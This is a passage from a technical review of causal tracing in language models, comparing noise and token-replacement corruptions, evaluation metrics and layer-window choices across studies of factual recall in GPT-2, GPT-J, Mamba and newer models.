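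For each question, they measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference between those two answers. If the model responded only to the question, the shift would favour Oracle in one case and Java in the other. In their first set of questions, presented as plain text, most of the variance came from a shift that both questions shared, and only 9% to 38% was specific to the property in the question. A component with a restoration effect after a swap may therefore be carrying facts about the subject that have little to do with the prompt.

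### Choosing a partner or drawing one at random

How much information a swap removes depends on the replacement subject. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple changes the country as well as the city, so a component that represents "France" can show an effect. If the replacement were a landmark in Lyon, the country would stay the same and that component would show no effect.

The way names are replaced can change which attention heads an experiment detects. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. They restored one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Using the logit difference, they detected seven heads when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and five when they left the second "John" alone and replaced the first mention of each name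 with a random name. Only three heads were detected both times, even though the model, the measure and the general method were the same.

Resampling draws the replacement subject at random, so researchers don't have to choose one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* set out the reasoning in 2022. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for some behaviour, they usually mean that its output contains no information relevant to that behaviour. The model may still depend on the output having its usual size and spread. To test the claim, researchers can replace the output with the same component's output on another input, chosen at random. The replacement has all the usual properties of that component's output, but no connection to the correct answer.

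Causal scrubbing extends this into a test of a whole hypothesis about how a model works. The researcher specifies which parts of the model compute which features, then simultaneously makes many of the replacements that the hypothesis permits. A part's output can be replaced with its output on any other input that has the same value of the feature assigned to that part, or on any input at all if the hypothesis treats the part as irrelevant. If the hypothesis is accurate, the model should perform as well as before.

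If the middle MLPs at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" supply only the city, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt about the Louvre should not change the model's answer, "Paris". Redwood Research applied the method to a small model that checks whether parentheses balance and to a two-layer language model that continues repeated text, but not to factual recall.

*Causal Scrubbing* also criticises Gaussian noise because it takes the model off its normal distribution and might have no effect on activations that are much larger than the noise. Meng and colleagues dealt with much of the second problem by scaling the noise to the embeddings.

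For factual recall, the simplest way to resample is to draw a random subject, and the result depends on which set of subjects it is drawn from. A subject from the same relation will still be a landmark. Drawing from all relations might produce "Honus Wagner is in the city of", which removes the original subject's category as well as its city and so comes closer to what noise removes. Every word in that prompt is real, but the model's training data will have contained few sentences like it.

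### What later studies located

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) followed Zhang and Nanda's advice and swapped subjects. Mamba has no attention layers or MLPs. Each layer is a single block in which one path brings in information from earlier tokens and another gates it.

They sampled 400 facts from six relations, including the cities of landmarks, the headquarters of companies and the sports of athletes. For each fact, they randomly chose another fact from the same relation with a different subject and a different answer. In their example, Pelé replaces Michael Jordan and the answer changes from basketball to soccer.

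Restoring a full state had strong effects at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and at the last prompt token in later layers. Meng and colleagues found the same two sites with noise. In Mamba, however, no component acted mainly at the early site. The output of the whole block had strong effects at both sites, and the path that brings in earlier tokens mattered only at the late one, much like attention in GPT models.

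For comparison, Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the same experiment on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. The MLP outputs had effects at the early site but not at the late one, which is direct evidence for the localization hypothesis without any noise. But they restored ten layers at a time, because restoring one showed hardly any pattern. They also did not test the same facts with noise, so their result shows that the MLP site can appear under replacement, but not whether it is weaker than under noise.

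They repeated the freezing experiment, fixing later outputs at the last subject token to their values from the corrupted run. In Mamba, freezing the block outputs sharply reduced the effect of restoring states before about layer 27. This version shares one weakness with the original, because the frozen outputs still carried information about the wrong subject, but they were at least outputs that the model produces for ordinary text.

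Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that left-to-right processing creates the early site in any architecture, because the model cannot recognise the subject and use it until the end of the name. Park and Jo's results complicate this idea, since their masked diffusion models had a weaker form of the same site without processing text from left to right.

#### Studies of full states in newer transformers

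Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used both corruptions on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which both have 32 layers. They first added noise of five standard deviations to the subject and restored one state at a time. The states with large effects were almost all at the subject's tokens, in the early to middle layers. They then ran pairs of prompts with different subjects and copied the subject's states from one run to the other. This also changed the answer mainly when the copied states came from the early to middle layers.

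In a further test, they copied averaged subject states from the first 15 layers. In 92% to 97% of cases, depending on the relation and the wording, the model then gave the same answer as when they changed the subject in the text itself. Results were similar whether the subject came before the relation ("Given France, its capital is") or after it ("The capital of France is").

The agreement between noise and swapping is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang and Xu copied full states. At the bottom of the network, copying the states of all the subject's tokens is the same as typing in the other name, so the swap has to work there. The depth at which it stops working is more informative, since by then later tokens have already received the relevant information. The experiment also doesn't separate MLPs from attention, or the last subject token from the rest of the name.

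In November 2026, Chen and colleagues provided more detail about that depth. They recorded how a swap changed the internal states in one question, added this change to another question about the same subject, and used the result to predict how a real swap would shift the second question's answers. They scored the predictions by the share of error removed compared with predicting no shift. Adding the change at the input gives a score of 100% by construction, while adding it at half depth gave between 46% and 70%, depending on the model.

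They also patched in the changes from a real swap of the same question. At half depth, they patched the subject's tokens and the later tokens separately and added the two effects. This removed only 49% to 69% of the error, although patching both at once reproduces the swap exactly. Some of the information has therefore left the subject's tokens by the middle of the network, and the two groups' effects don't simply add up. Seven-eighths of the way through the network, patching only the later tokens removed most of the error. Chen and colleagues cite a similar pattern from a 2026 workshop paper by Divyansh Agarwal, in which patches at the subject's tokens worked in early and middle layers and patches at the final token worked only in late ones.

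Some researchers swap subjects without trying to locate factual recall. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses pairs such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of" to build a dataset of patching results for Llama-3.1-8B and a Qwen model. The prompts list the possible answers so that the two subjects lead to clearly different next tokens, but this also lets the model copy its answer from the list. The dataset limits how often each combination of token and layer appears, so the number of examples for a combination doesn't indicate where the model recalls facts.

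### The costs of replacement

Suitable pairs are harder to find than single facts. CounterFact has 21,919 records, while PairedFacts has 145 pairs. Wang and Xu used two wordings to test whether a model could recall each fact. Across the nine relations they list, 1,415 of 2,426 facts passed this test for Mistral and 1,466 for Llama, or about 60% each. If recall of one fact were independent of recall of another, both members of a random pair would pass only about 35% of the time, before any matching on length.

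The length requirement excludes many of the remaining pairs, and because tokenizers differ, a pair that matches in one model may not match in another. Researchers can relax the requirement by aligning only the last token of each name. But then a state from the middle of a long name may have no counterpart in a short one such as "Pelé", and in models like GPT-2 the restored state may come from a different position in the prompt. Chen and colleagues kept the equal-length rule and list it as a limitation of their study. The facts that can be paired may also be unrepresentative, since subjects with very long names or no obvious counterpart are likely to drop out.

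Noise doesn't require a matching second subject, which helps explain why researchers still use it. In their June 2026 study of mixture-of-experts models, Lu and colleagues needed only a wrong answer for each fact, which CounterFact supplies. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the wrong one is "Milan". They checked only 390 records to find 256 usable facts for Qwen3, and 581 to find the same number for Mixtral. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement whenever possible, but they accept noise when the tokens don't line up or no comparable subject exists.

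## The two corruptions compared on the same facts

PairedFacts lets a researcher corrupt the same prompts in both ways, so a difference in the results can't come from the choice of facts. Zhang and Nanda presented this comparison, with GPT-2 XL as their main model, at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

### The peak in GPT-2 XL

Zhang and Nanda corrupted each prompt once with the original noise procedure and once by swapping in the other prompt of its pair. After each corruption, they restored the clean MLP outputs at the last subject token in a window of five adjacent layers, and moved the window up through the network. They repeated the experiment with windows of three and ten layers and scored the runs by both probability and logit difference.

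With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. This is close to the peak centred on layer 17 that Meng and colleagues found with ten-layer windows, although the two sets of facts come from the same data and may overlap. With replacement, the peak no longer stood out by either measure.

Across window sizes, the peak effect of restoring the middle MLPs was two to five times as large after noise as after token replacement. The replacement curve alone would give a researcher little reason to single out the middle layers, but it doesn't show that their MLPs do nothing.

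"Peak" here means the highest point outside the bottom of the network. Restoring the first three layers also had large effects, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because the first MLP, in layer 0, strongly influences GPT-2's output on any task. A large effect there is therefore not evidence about facts in particular. The count of three is consistent with the five-layer window, since windows centred on layers 0, 1 and 2 include the first MLP and the window centred on layer 3 does not. Only one attention layer comes before the first MLP, so its input is little more than the token itself, and restoring its output may mostly repair the word "Tower".

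Some of the gap in logit difference could arise because the two corruptions leave different amounts to recover. Each pair is used in both directions, so swapping must reverse the sign of the average logit difference, from 6.85 to −6.85. That leaves 13.7 for a restored state to recover. If noise removes the subject completely, the average falls to about 0, which leaves only 6.85 to recover. A component that moved the logit difference by the same amount in both runs would then score twice as high under noise.

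However, a component that supplies the city should move the logit difference further after a swap, because restoring it both adds support for "Paris" and removes support for "Kyoto". In the simplest case, the two doublings cancel. Scale could therefore explain a factor of about two, but not five.

The curves are also averages over facts that may each peak in a different layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for locating and editing facts, reports how much the traced layer can move when only the wording changes:

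| Prompt | Answer | Layer that causal tracing picked |
|---|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 |

The averages alone can't rule out that replacement scatters the peaks of individual facts more widely than noise does. That scatter would make the average replacement curve look flat even if every fact had its own peak.

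Replacement gives more support than noise to another part of the localization hypothesis, the claim about the last subject token. Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP outputs at every position in the prompt, again with a window of five layers. They added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens. By probability, this ratio was 4.33 under replacement and 1.74 under noise. By logit difference, it was 1.22 under replacement and 0.77 under noise. The ratio depends heavily on the measure, but it was higher under replacement by both. The totals include the bottom layers, though, so they don't show that the middle MLPs are responsible.

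Zhang and Nanda say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated, and they point out that replacement gives the sharper peak on some other tasks. Their recommendations go a little further, calling it conceivable that noise could lead to unreliable or illusory results. The comparison alone can't settle the matter, because it measures how far the two methods disagree, and there was no independent record of where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact to check either method against.

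### GPT-2 Large and GPT-J

Zhang and Nanda repeated the comparison in GPT-2 Large, a smaller model of the same family, with windows of three and five layers. Noise again gave a more pronounced concentration in the early-to-middle MLPs, though Zhang and Nanda don't give a ratio for this model. The gap is therefore probably not specific to one network. But both models have the same design, and OpenAI trained them on the same kind of text, so the result is only weak evidence about other families.

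GPT-J would have been a better test of that, because a different group trained it on different data, and its attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer instead of one after the other. Zhang and Nanda ran both corruptions on facts in GPT-J, restoring five MLP outputs at a time at every position. They used these runs to check whether probability highlights the last subject token more than logit difference does, and found that it does. They did not report how the heights of the noise and replacement peaks compared, so their evidence for the gap on facts comes entirely from the GPT-2 family.

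### Tasks on which the gap shrinks or reverses

The clearest case in which replacement gave the sharper peak was GPT-J doing arithmetic. Zhang and Nanda showed the model two worked examples and a third problem to complete. They used numbers up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication, because the tokenizer splits large numbers into several tokens. They started with 200 prompts and discarded those the model got wrong.

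Zhang and Nanda then either added noise to the two numbers in the last problem or replaced them with two other random numbers, and restored one MLP output at a time at the end of the prompt. For addition and subtraction, the effect was up to four times as concentrated with replacement as with noise. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. They take this as a sign that the choice of corruption can affect results rather unpredictably.

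However, the arithmetic experiment also used a different model, restored single layers instead of windows, and did so at the end of the prompt instead of at the last subject token. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal. Without a reported comparison of peak heights for facts in GPT-J, it isn't clear that the direction changes within one model.

The worked examples may also matter. They indicate that a number should come next, and adding noise to the last problem doesn't change them. Noise therefore probably removes less general information here than it does from a prompt about a landmark. This could explain why noise loses its advantage, but not why replacement overtakes it.

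#### Attention heads in the greater-than task

Two other comparisons concern attention heads, so they are evidence about the two methods in general but not about the role of MLPs in recalling facts.

In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and any ending above 45 is correct. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01", restored one head at a time, and averaged the effects over 300 prompts. They describe the noise results as extremely noisy and report little overlap between the heads they found with each corruption.

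Their lists of heads suggest somewhat more agreement than this. The table below counts the heads that helped performance. KL divergence, the third measure, compares the model's whole output distribution with the clean run's.

| Measure | Heads found with replacement | Heads found with noise | Heads found with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Probability | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| KL divergence | 4 | 7 | 3 |

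The two corruptions agree on three out of five heads when the metric is logit difference. With probability or KL divergence, noise identifies most of the heads that replacement does, plus several others. The noise results are also less consistent across metrics. One head in layer 6 helps performance according to probability and KL divergence but hurts it according to logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda consider the replacement results more reasonable, partly because they include four heads that Hanna and colleagues had found in 2023 with more elaborate methods. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because Hanna and colleagues had used the same "01" replacement, and two experiments that corrupt the prompt in the same way are more likely to identify the same heads.

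#### Completing a Python docstring

The last comparison used a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. The model reads a Python function and must supply the next argument name in the function's documentation, which it gets right 56% of the time. Zhang and Nanda corrupted that name where it appears earlier in the code, either by adding noise or by replacing it with a random English word. They then restored each head at each position separately on 200 examples.

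Replacement detected seven combinations of head and position when effects were measured by logit difference, while noise detected fourteen, four of them with negative effects. Both corruptions detected the same two heads when effects were measured by probability. These two heads appeared under every combination of corruption and measure and usually had the largest effects, so noise did find the most important heads on this task. Heimersheim and Janiak had already identified them in 2023 as the heads that move the argument name to the output.

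### Newer models

Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones for future work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated their comparison on factual recall in a newer model. Researchers have traced facts in many newer models, but nearly always with only one corruption.

Most studies have used noise. Choe and colleagues used it to trace 17 models, Park and Jo used it to trace diffusion models, and Lu and colleagues used it in their mixture-of-experts study. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, used it on SpiritLM, a model of speech and text built on Llama 2. With written prompts, they found nearly the same pattern in SpiritLM as in its text-only base model, with strong effects at the subject's tokens, especially in the middle MLPs. When they gave SpiritLM the same kind of prompts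 in synthetic speech, the effects were much weaker and more spread out.

Other researchers have used only replacement, as Sen Sharma and colleagues did in Mamba and Pythia. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) pairs true and false statements that follow the same token pattern, such as a three-token city name and a one-token country name in a fixed sentence. Only about a third to a half of the original statements fit the patterns. The advice to avoid noise has also spread beyond language. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which examines transformers that produce mathematical formulas, cites Zhang and Nanda as a reason not to patch with noise and uses replacement among other methods. Studies that follow this advice lack the noise runs needed to compare the two corruptions.

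Wang and Xu used both corruptions on facts, but they patched a different set of states with each, so the sizes of the effects cannot be compared. Comparing noise results from one study with replacement results from another would not help either, because the facts, models, windows and measures all differ.

Studies can also differ in which facts they include. Lu and colleagues kept only facts with a large enough margin between the clean and the noised run. This makes sense for studying restoration, since there is nothing to restore if the noise doesn't disrupt recall. But it selects facts on which noise works well, so a fair comparison would have to apply the same test to replacement.

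Lu and colleagues also ran a control to test whether restoring almost any clean signal would help a run badly damaged by noise. In the Qwen3 model, restoring the contribution of their chosen expert raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, while inserting that expert's contribution from a different fact lowered it by 0.032. The expert's effect under noise was therefore specific to the fact. Most of the original gain came from the right answer's score, which rose by 0.394, while the wrong answer's score fell by only 0.069. Nobody appears to have run the same control on the middle MLPs at the last subject token.

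#### Direct comparisons on other tasks

Two studies from 2026 compared noise with a more natural corruption in newer models, though neither tested factual recall. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which its developers had trained to switch from English to French after a sequence of three Latin words. The researchers corrupted these words by replacing their embeddings with either pure noise or the embeddings of randomly chosen common English words. They then restored the full state at the last position and measured how much of the switch to French returned.

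At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two corruptions gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, restoring the state recovered 1% of the effect under Gaussian noise and 47% under token replacement.

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference at layer 3 to the next few layers, where attention heads gather information from the other tokens of the trigger. If those tokens contain noise, the heads can't complete the signal. The restored state is more likely to survive when ordinary words fill those positions. Noise thus made an early state look less important, which is the opposite of its effect on the middle MLPs in GPT-2 XL. This also seems to conflict with a remark elsewhere in the same paper that noise inflates the estimates for early layers.

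If the same explanation applies to facts, the results of the two corruptions should differ most while the model is still combining the tokens of a multi-token name, and less afterward. Nobody seems to have tested this on facts, and the trigger experiment restored full states, so it doesn't show what would happen with MLP outputs.

In the second study, noise often failed to change the answer. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, asked three vision-language models whether a request was safe given an image. The images came in pairs that differed only in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one of them. Among the 66 cases in which a model judged both images of a pair correctly, adding noise to the unsafe image changed the verdict to "safe" in only 28. Swapping in the safe image changes the verdict in all 66 by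 construction, because a model that judges both images correctly must give them different verdicts.

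## How the metric and the number of restored layers affect the comparison

Noise produced a peak in the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high as token replacement did. Part of such a gap can come from how the effect is measured. Zhang and Nanda also varied the metric for scoring a restored run and the number of layers restored at once, and both change the height of the peak even when the corruption stays the same.

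### The same push from different starting points

Suppose that restoring a component adds $\delta$ to the logit of the right answer and changes no other logit. If the right answer had probability $p$ before, it now has

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\delta}}$$

In Meng and colleagues' experiment, the right answer had an average probability of 8.47% after noise. Adding one to the answer's logit raises that to about 20%. After a swap, the right answer usually starts much lower because the new subject has a different answer. The table compares 8.47% with an illustrative starting probability of 0.5%, which was not measured.

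| Logits added | From 8.47% to | Gain in points | From 0.5% to (illustrative) | Gain in points | Ratio of the gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.1% | 11.6 | 1.35% | 0.85 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 40.6% | 32.1 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 65.0% | 56.5 | 9.2% | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 93.2% | 84.7 | 42.7% | 42.2 | 2.0 |

An increase of one logit raises the probability almost fourteen times as much from the higher starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an increase of two logits, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. They prefer to measure in logits because a component adds a vector to the residual stream, which tends to change the logits by a fixed amount regardless of what the other components have contributed.

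Zhang and Nanda's averages allow a rough estimate of the real starting point after a swap. On a typical PairedFacts prompt, the model gives the prompt's own answer a probability of 49.0% and a logit 6.85 higher than its partner's answer, which leaves the partner's answer with about 0.05%. The true average is probably higher, because a few pairs with closely matched answers would raise it. On two other tasks, Zhang and Nanda report the difference between noise and swaps directly. In the sentences about John and Mary, the right name had a probability of 13% after noise and 3% after a swap. In arithmetic, the right answer usually had a tiny probability after a swap, but not after noise.

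At the original peak, restoring ten MLP outputs raised the average probability from 8.47% to 15.0%, which by the formula corresponds to a push of roughly 0.65 logits. (The figure is approximate because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging logits.) From a starting probability of 0.5%, the same push would add 0.45 percentage points instead of 6.5. Softmax alone could therefore make the replacement peak about fourteen times lower, a larger gap than Zhang and Nanda found. So a lower probability peak is not evidence that the middle MLPs do less after a swap.

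However, softmax explains the replacement curve's low peak better than its flatness. In the table, doubling the logit increase from one to two multiplies the probability gain by 2.8 from the higher starting point and by 3.6 from the lower one. Measuring probability should therefore shrink the whole replacement curve but increase the relative differences between its layers. If the middle layers stood out in logits, they should stand out even more in probability relative to their neighbours, although a reader might miss this on a graph that also shows the much taller noise curve.

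Dividing by the total effect doesn't fix the problem. When the clean probability is 27.0%, adding one logit recovers 63% of the drop after noise, but only 3% when the corrupted probability is 0.5%. The fraction also becomes erratic when corruption barely lowers the probability, which is why Park and Jo left out facts with a clean probability below 10% when they compared models at equal confidence.

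Their results suggest that confidence changes the height of a peak more easily than its location. They divided each model's facts into thirds by clean probability. In all four models, the peak was higher in the most confident third than in the least confident one. In LLaDA, for example, it rose from 17.7% to 31.0% of the drop. The peak stayed in the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token throughout.

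A different probability measure can even reverse which corruption looks stronger. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues proposed a measure for arithmetic that includes the gain in the right answer's probability divided by its corrupted probability. Zhang and Nanda got an extremely pronounced peak when they used it with replacement, which they traced to the tiny denominator. In the table, adding five logits raises a probability of 8.47% by ten times its starting value, and a probability of 0.5% by 84 times. The first gain is twice as large in percentage points but about eight times smaller by this relative measure.

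### Components that lower the right answer

Probability has another weakness when the starting point is low. It can't fall below zero, so restoring a component can never take away more than the corrupted run had left:

$$P_{*,\text{restored}}(o) - P_*(o) \ge -P_*(o)$$

If the corruption has already pushed the right answer close to zero, a component that lowers it further will show almost no effect.

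Zhang and Nanda showed that probability can miss attention heads that work against the right answer. They examined two such heads in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about John and Mary. After a swap, the right name had an average probability of 0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027, which meant removing nearly all of that probability. One head scored −0.022 and went undetected, although logit difference detected it in the same experiment. After noise, the right name started at 0.13, and probability detected both heads.

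They then replaced every name in the sentence with an unrelated one, which cut the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Probability now detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both. For this reason, they generally advise against using probability.

The same limit affects averages over facts. When the right answer starts at 8.47%, restoring a state can raise its probability by up to 91.5 points but lower it by only 8.47. When the answer starts at 0.5%, its probability can fall by only half a point. For names like Mitsubishi Electric and Madame de Montesson, where an early word determines the answer, restoring the clean state at the last subject token may make the right answer less likely. Because the probability has so little room to fall, facts like these can barely reduce the average, so that token may look more consistently helpful than it is.

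KL divergence avoids the blind spot because it measures any departure from the clean run's output. Heimersheim and Nanda note the drawback that it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

### What logit difference should give in a linear model

Logit difference has neither of these problems, but the two corruptions also have different starting values on this scale. The gap to recover is 13.7 after a swap, but only about 6.85 after noise that removes the subject completely. In a simple model, this difference doesn't matter.

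Take a pair of subjects $s$ and $s'$ with answers $r$ and $r'$. Let $u_j(x)$ be the amount that component $j$ contributes to $z_r - z_{r'}$ when the subject is $x$. Averaged over both directions, the component's clean contribution is

$$c_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_j(s) - u_j(s')\right]$$

and the clean logit difference is the sum of these contributions, $D = \sum_j c_j$. Swapping the subjects swaps the two terms in the bracket, so the average contribution after a swap is exactly $-c_j$. After noise that leaves no trace of either name, the component's output is the same for both prompts, the two terms cancel, and the average contribution is 0. The normalised restoration effects are then

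$$\text{replacement: } \frac{c_j-(-c_j)}{D-(-D)} = \frac{c_j}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{noise: } \frac{c_j-0}{D-0} = \frac{c_j}{D}$$

Restoring a component that contributes 1 logit recovers 2 of 13.7 logits after a swap and 1 of 6.85 after noise. Both fractions are 0.146 because the swap doubles both the total distance and the component's effect, so the two corruptions should give the same result.

This is a derivation and not a measurement, and it rests on three assumptions:

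1. The logit difference is a sum of the components' contributions, and restoring one component doesn't change the others.
2. The researcher averages over both directions of each pair before dividing.
3. Noise weakens every component's contribution by the same fraction.

The third assumption doesn't require the noise to remove the subject completely. If every component keeps 30% of its contribution, for example, the effect and the distance both shrink to 70% of their values under complete removal, and their ratio stays the same.

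If noise damaged the middle MLPs more than other components, it would make them look more important than they are. For example, if noise erased their contribution entirely but removed only half of the total logit difference, they would score twice as high under noise as under replacement, even with no interaction between components. Measuring the logit difference that remains after noise would show how much of the gap between the two methods this explanation could account for.

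The first assumption is more likely to fail. For example, three components might each supply a city, and a later component might output the city with the most support. Noise stops all three from supplying a city, so restoring one is enough to produce "Paris". After token replacement, the other two still supply "Kyoto", so restoring one does not change the output. The measured effect therefore differs even though the restored component does the same thing in both runs. No one has shown that GPT-2 XL recalls facts this way, but this mechanism would produce a gap in the right direction, and using logit difference as the metric would not remove it.

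If this explanation is right, restoring two of the three components would also be enough after a swap, so the gap between the corruptions should narrow as the window widens. Zhang and Nanda report ratios of two to five across windows of three, five and ten layers, but they don't state which window gave which ratio.

Patches that merely break the model can't explain the gap between noise and token replacement. Such a patch brings the logit difference to about zero. After token replacement, that scores about half, like layer 30 in the invented example with three cities. After noise, the logit difference is already near zero, so the patch gains nothing. This error would make the replacement peaks too high, but Zhang and Nanda found them lower than the noise peaks.

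In noise experiments, the researcher must also choose a wrong answer, and a fixed choice, such as "Milan" against "Virginia" in Lu and colleagues' work, can add a bias. If the model assigns one of these words a higher probability after any noised subject, that difference becomes part of the baseline. This doesn't affect unnormalised restoration effects, because the baseline cancels when one run is subtracted from the other. But it does change the total drop, and therefore the share of it that a component seems to recover.

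### Why probability favours the last subject token

The choice of measure also affects where in the prompt the effects appear. The table below gives Zhang and Nanda's ratios of the MLP effects at the last subject token to those at the middle subject tokens. The third row shows how much the ratio changes when only the measure changes, and the last column shows how much it changes when only the corruption changes.

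| | Replacement | Noise | Replacement ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.33 | 1.74 | 2.5 |
| Logit difference | 1.22 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Probability ÷ logit difference | 3.5 | 2.3 | |

The choice of metric affects the comparison more than the choice of corruption. With noise, switching from probability to logit difference brings the ratio below 1, meaning that the middle subject tokens have a larger total effect than the last subject token. Meng and colleagues based their case for the last subject token on results that used both noise and probability. Zhang and Nanda found that the metric had the same influence when they restored windows of three and ten layers.

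One possible reason is that a few large increases in logits raise probability more than many small ones with the same total. Suppose the last subject token gives one increase of 4 logits, in one layer or for one fact, while the middle tokens give four separate increases of 1 logit. Starting from 8.47%, the single increase adds 75 points and the four small ones add 46.5 in total, a ratio of 1.6. Starting from 0.5%, they add 21 and 3.4 points, a ratio of 6.2. If effects at the last subject token are more concentrated than those at the middle tokens, probability would exaggerate its importance under both corruptions, and more so under replacement, which matches the pattern in the table. The numbers in this example are invented, though, and confirming the explanation would require the actual spread of the effects.

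The logit-difference ratios, 1.22 and 0.77, are therefore better evidence that replacement favours the last subject token. They are also much less dramatic.

All four ratios include the bottom layers, where five-layer windows count the large effect of the first MLP three times. Suppose the bottom layers contributed 3 units at each position, and the middle layers contributed 3 at the last subject token and 1 at the middle tokens. The overall ratio would be 6/4, or 1.5, although the ratio for the middle layers alone would be 3. With other numbers, the bottom layers alone could produce a high ratio. Recomputing the ratios without those layers would show whether the middle MLPs have a larger effect at the last subject token.

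### Restoring several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs ten at a time because restoring a single one did almost nothing. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the grouping contributes to the peak. They restored each MLP output at the last subject token separately, added up the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. For a five-layer window centred on layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6.

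With noise as the corruption and probability as the measure, as in the original experiment, restoring a window of layers together gave a higher peak than summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak was 1.40 times as high for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. For the other combinations of corruption, measure and window size, it was typically at least 20% higher.

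Restoring single layers produced a weak peak in the middle layers or none at all, whichever corruption or metric was used. With noise and probability, a fairly weak peak appeared at layer 15. The large disagreement between noise and replacement therefore appears when several MLPs are restored together, and it concerns what those layers do as a group.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two causes for the extra effect. One is that joint restoration keeps corrupted information out of the window. If a researcher restores only layer 15, the MLPs in layers 16 to 19 still compute from a corrupted state and add corrupted outputs to the residual stream. Restoring layers 15 to 19 together also replaces those outputs. The other is that several layers may together carry out one step of the computation that no single layer can achieve, such as a large boost to the right answer's logit.

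In a linear network whose layers reinforce each other, the sum of the single-layer effects should usually be larger than the joint effect, because the sum counts some of the information twice. Suppose layer B builds on the output of layer A. Restoring A alone has a direct effect $a$ plus an effect $t$ that passes through B. Restoring B alone has an effect $b$, and B's clean output already includes what it received from A. The separate effects add up to $a + b + t$, but restoring both layers gives only $a + b$, because B's output is then fixed and A can no longer influence it. A joint effect 40% to 75% larger than the sum means that the layers interact non-linearly, that later layers partly cancel a restored output, or that the metric itself is non-linear.

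Softmax accounts for some of the excess, since probability is non-linear in the logits. Restoring ten layers in Meng and colleagues' experiment added about 0.65 logits. Split evenly, that is 0.065 logits per layer, and each layer alone would raise the probability from 8.47% by 0.51 percentage points. Ten such increases add up to 5.1 points, while restoring the layers together adds 6.5, which is 1.27 times as much. Softmax could thus produce almost half of the 59% excess for ten layers even if the layers didn't interact. This estimate is rough because it uses numbers from a different set of facts. Zhang and Nanda's figure of at least 20% also covers logit difference, so softmax is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

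#### Where a wide window puts the peak

Widening the window can also change the layer at which the effect peaks. Hase and colleagues traced their 652 facts in GPT-J with several window sizes. Wider windows produced larger effects, and narrower windows moved many facts' peaks towards the first and last layers.

They attribute this mainly to clipping at the ends of the network. With a ten-layer window, the result reported for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, because no layers lie below it, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4, so a fact that depends mostly on layer 1 may appear to peak at layer 5. In a model with only 28 layers, clipping affects a sizeable part of the network, including some of the layers that editing methods change in GPT-J. It doesn't affect the peak in GPT-2 XL, because the window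 centred on layer 17 is far from both ends.

A window also blurs the effect of a single decisive layer. With a width of five, restoring that layer will bring the answer back from five different window positions. Hase and colleagues classed a fact's effects as concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak had half its effect or more. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. A fact that depended on exactly one layer in the middle of the network would normally fail this test, because four other window positions would match the peak, so the count is weak evidence of how many layers each fact needs.

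#### When one layer is enough

Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first and using windows only when the effects are small. The size of single-layer effects varies between studies, even for the same model. In LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found a large effect from a single MLP output, while Park and Jo used ten-layer windows because they considered a single layer's contribution too small to recover the prediction. However, the two groups used different facts.

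The number of layers that must be restored to see an effect also depends on the tracing method. In GPT-2 XL, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaced the subject with an optimised vector instead of adding noise, and reported that restoring just one layer sometimes had a visible effect. For models that take both images and text, *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding noise to the image tokens and the relevant words revealed no important MLP or attention layers, even with ten-layer windows. A modified tracing method that restored one layer at a time did find important early MLP layers in the same kind of model.

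## Evidence that noise takes the model off its normal distribution

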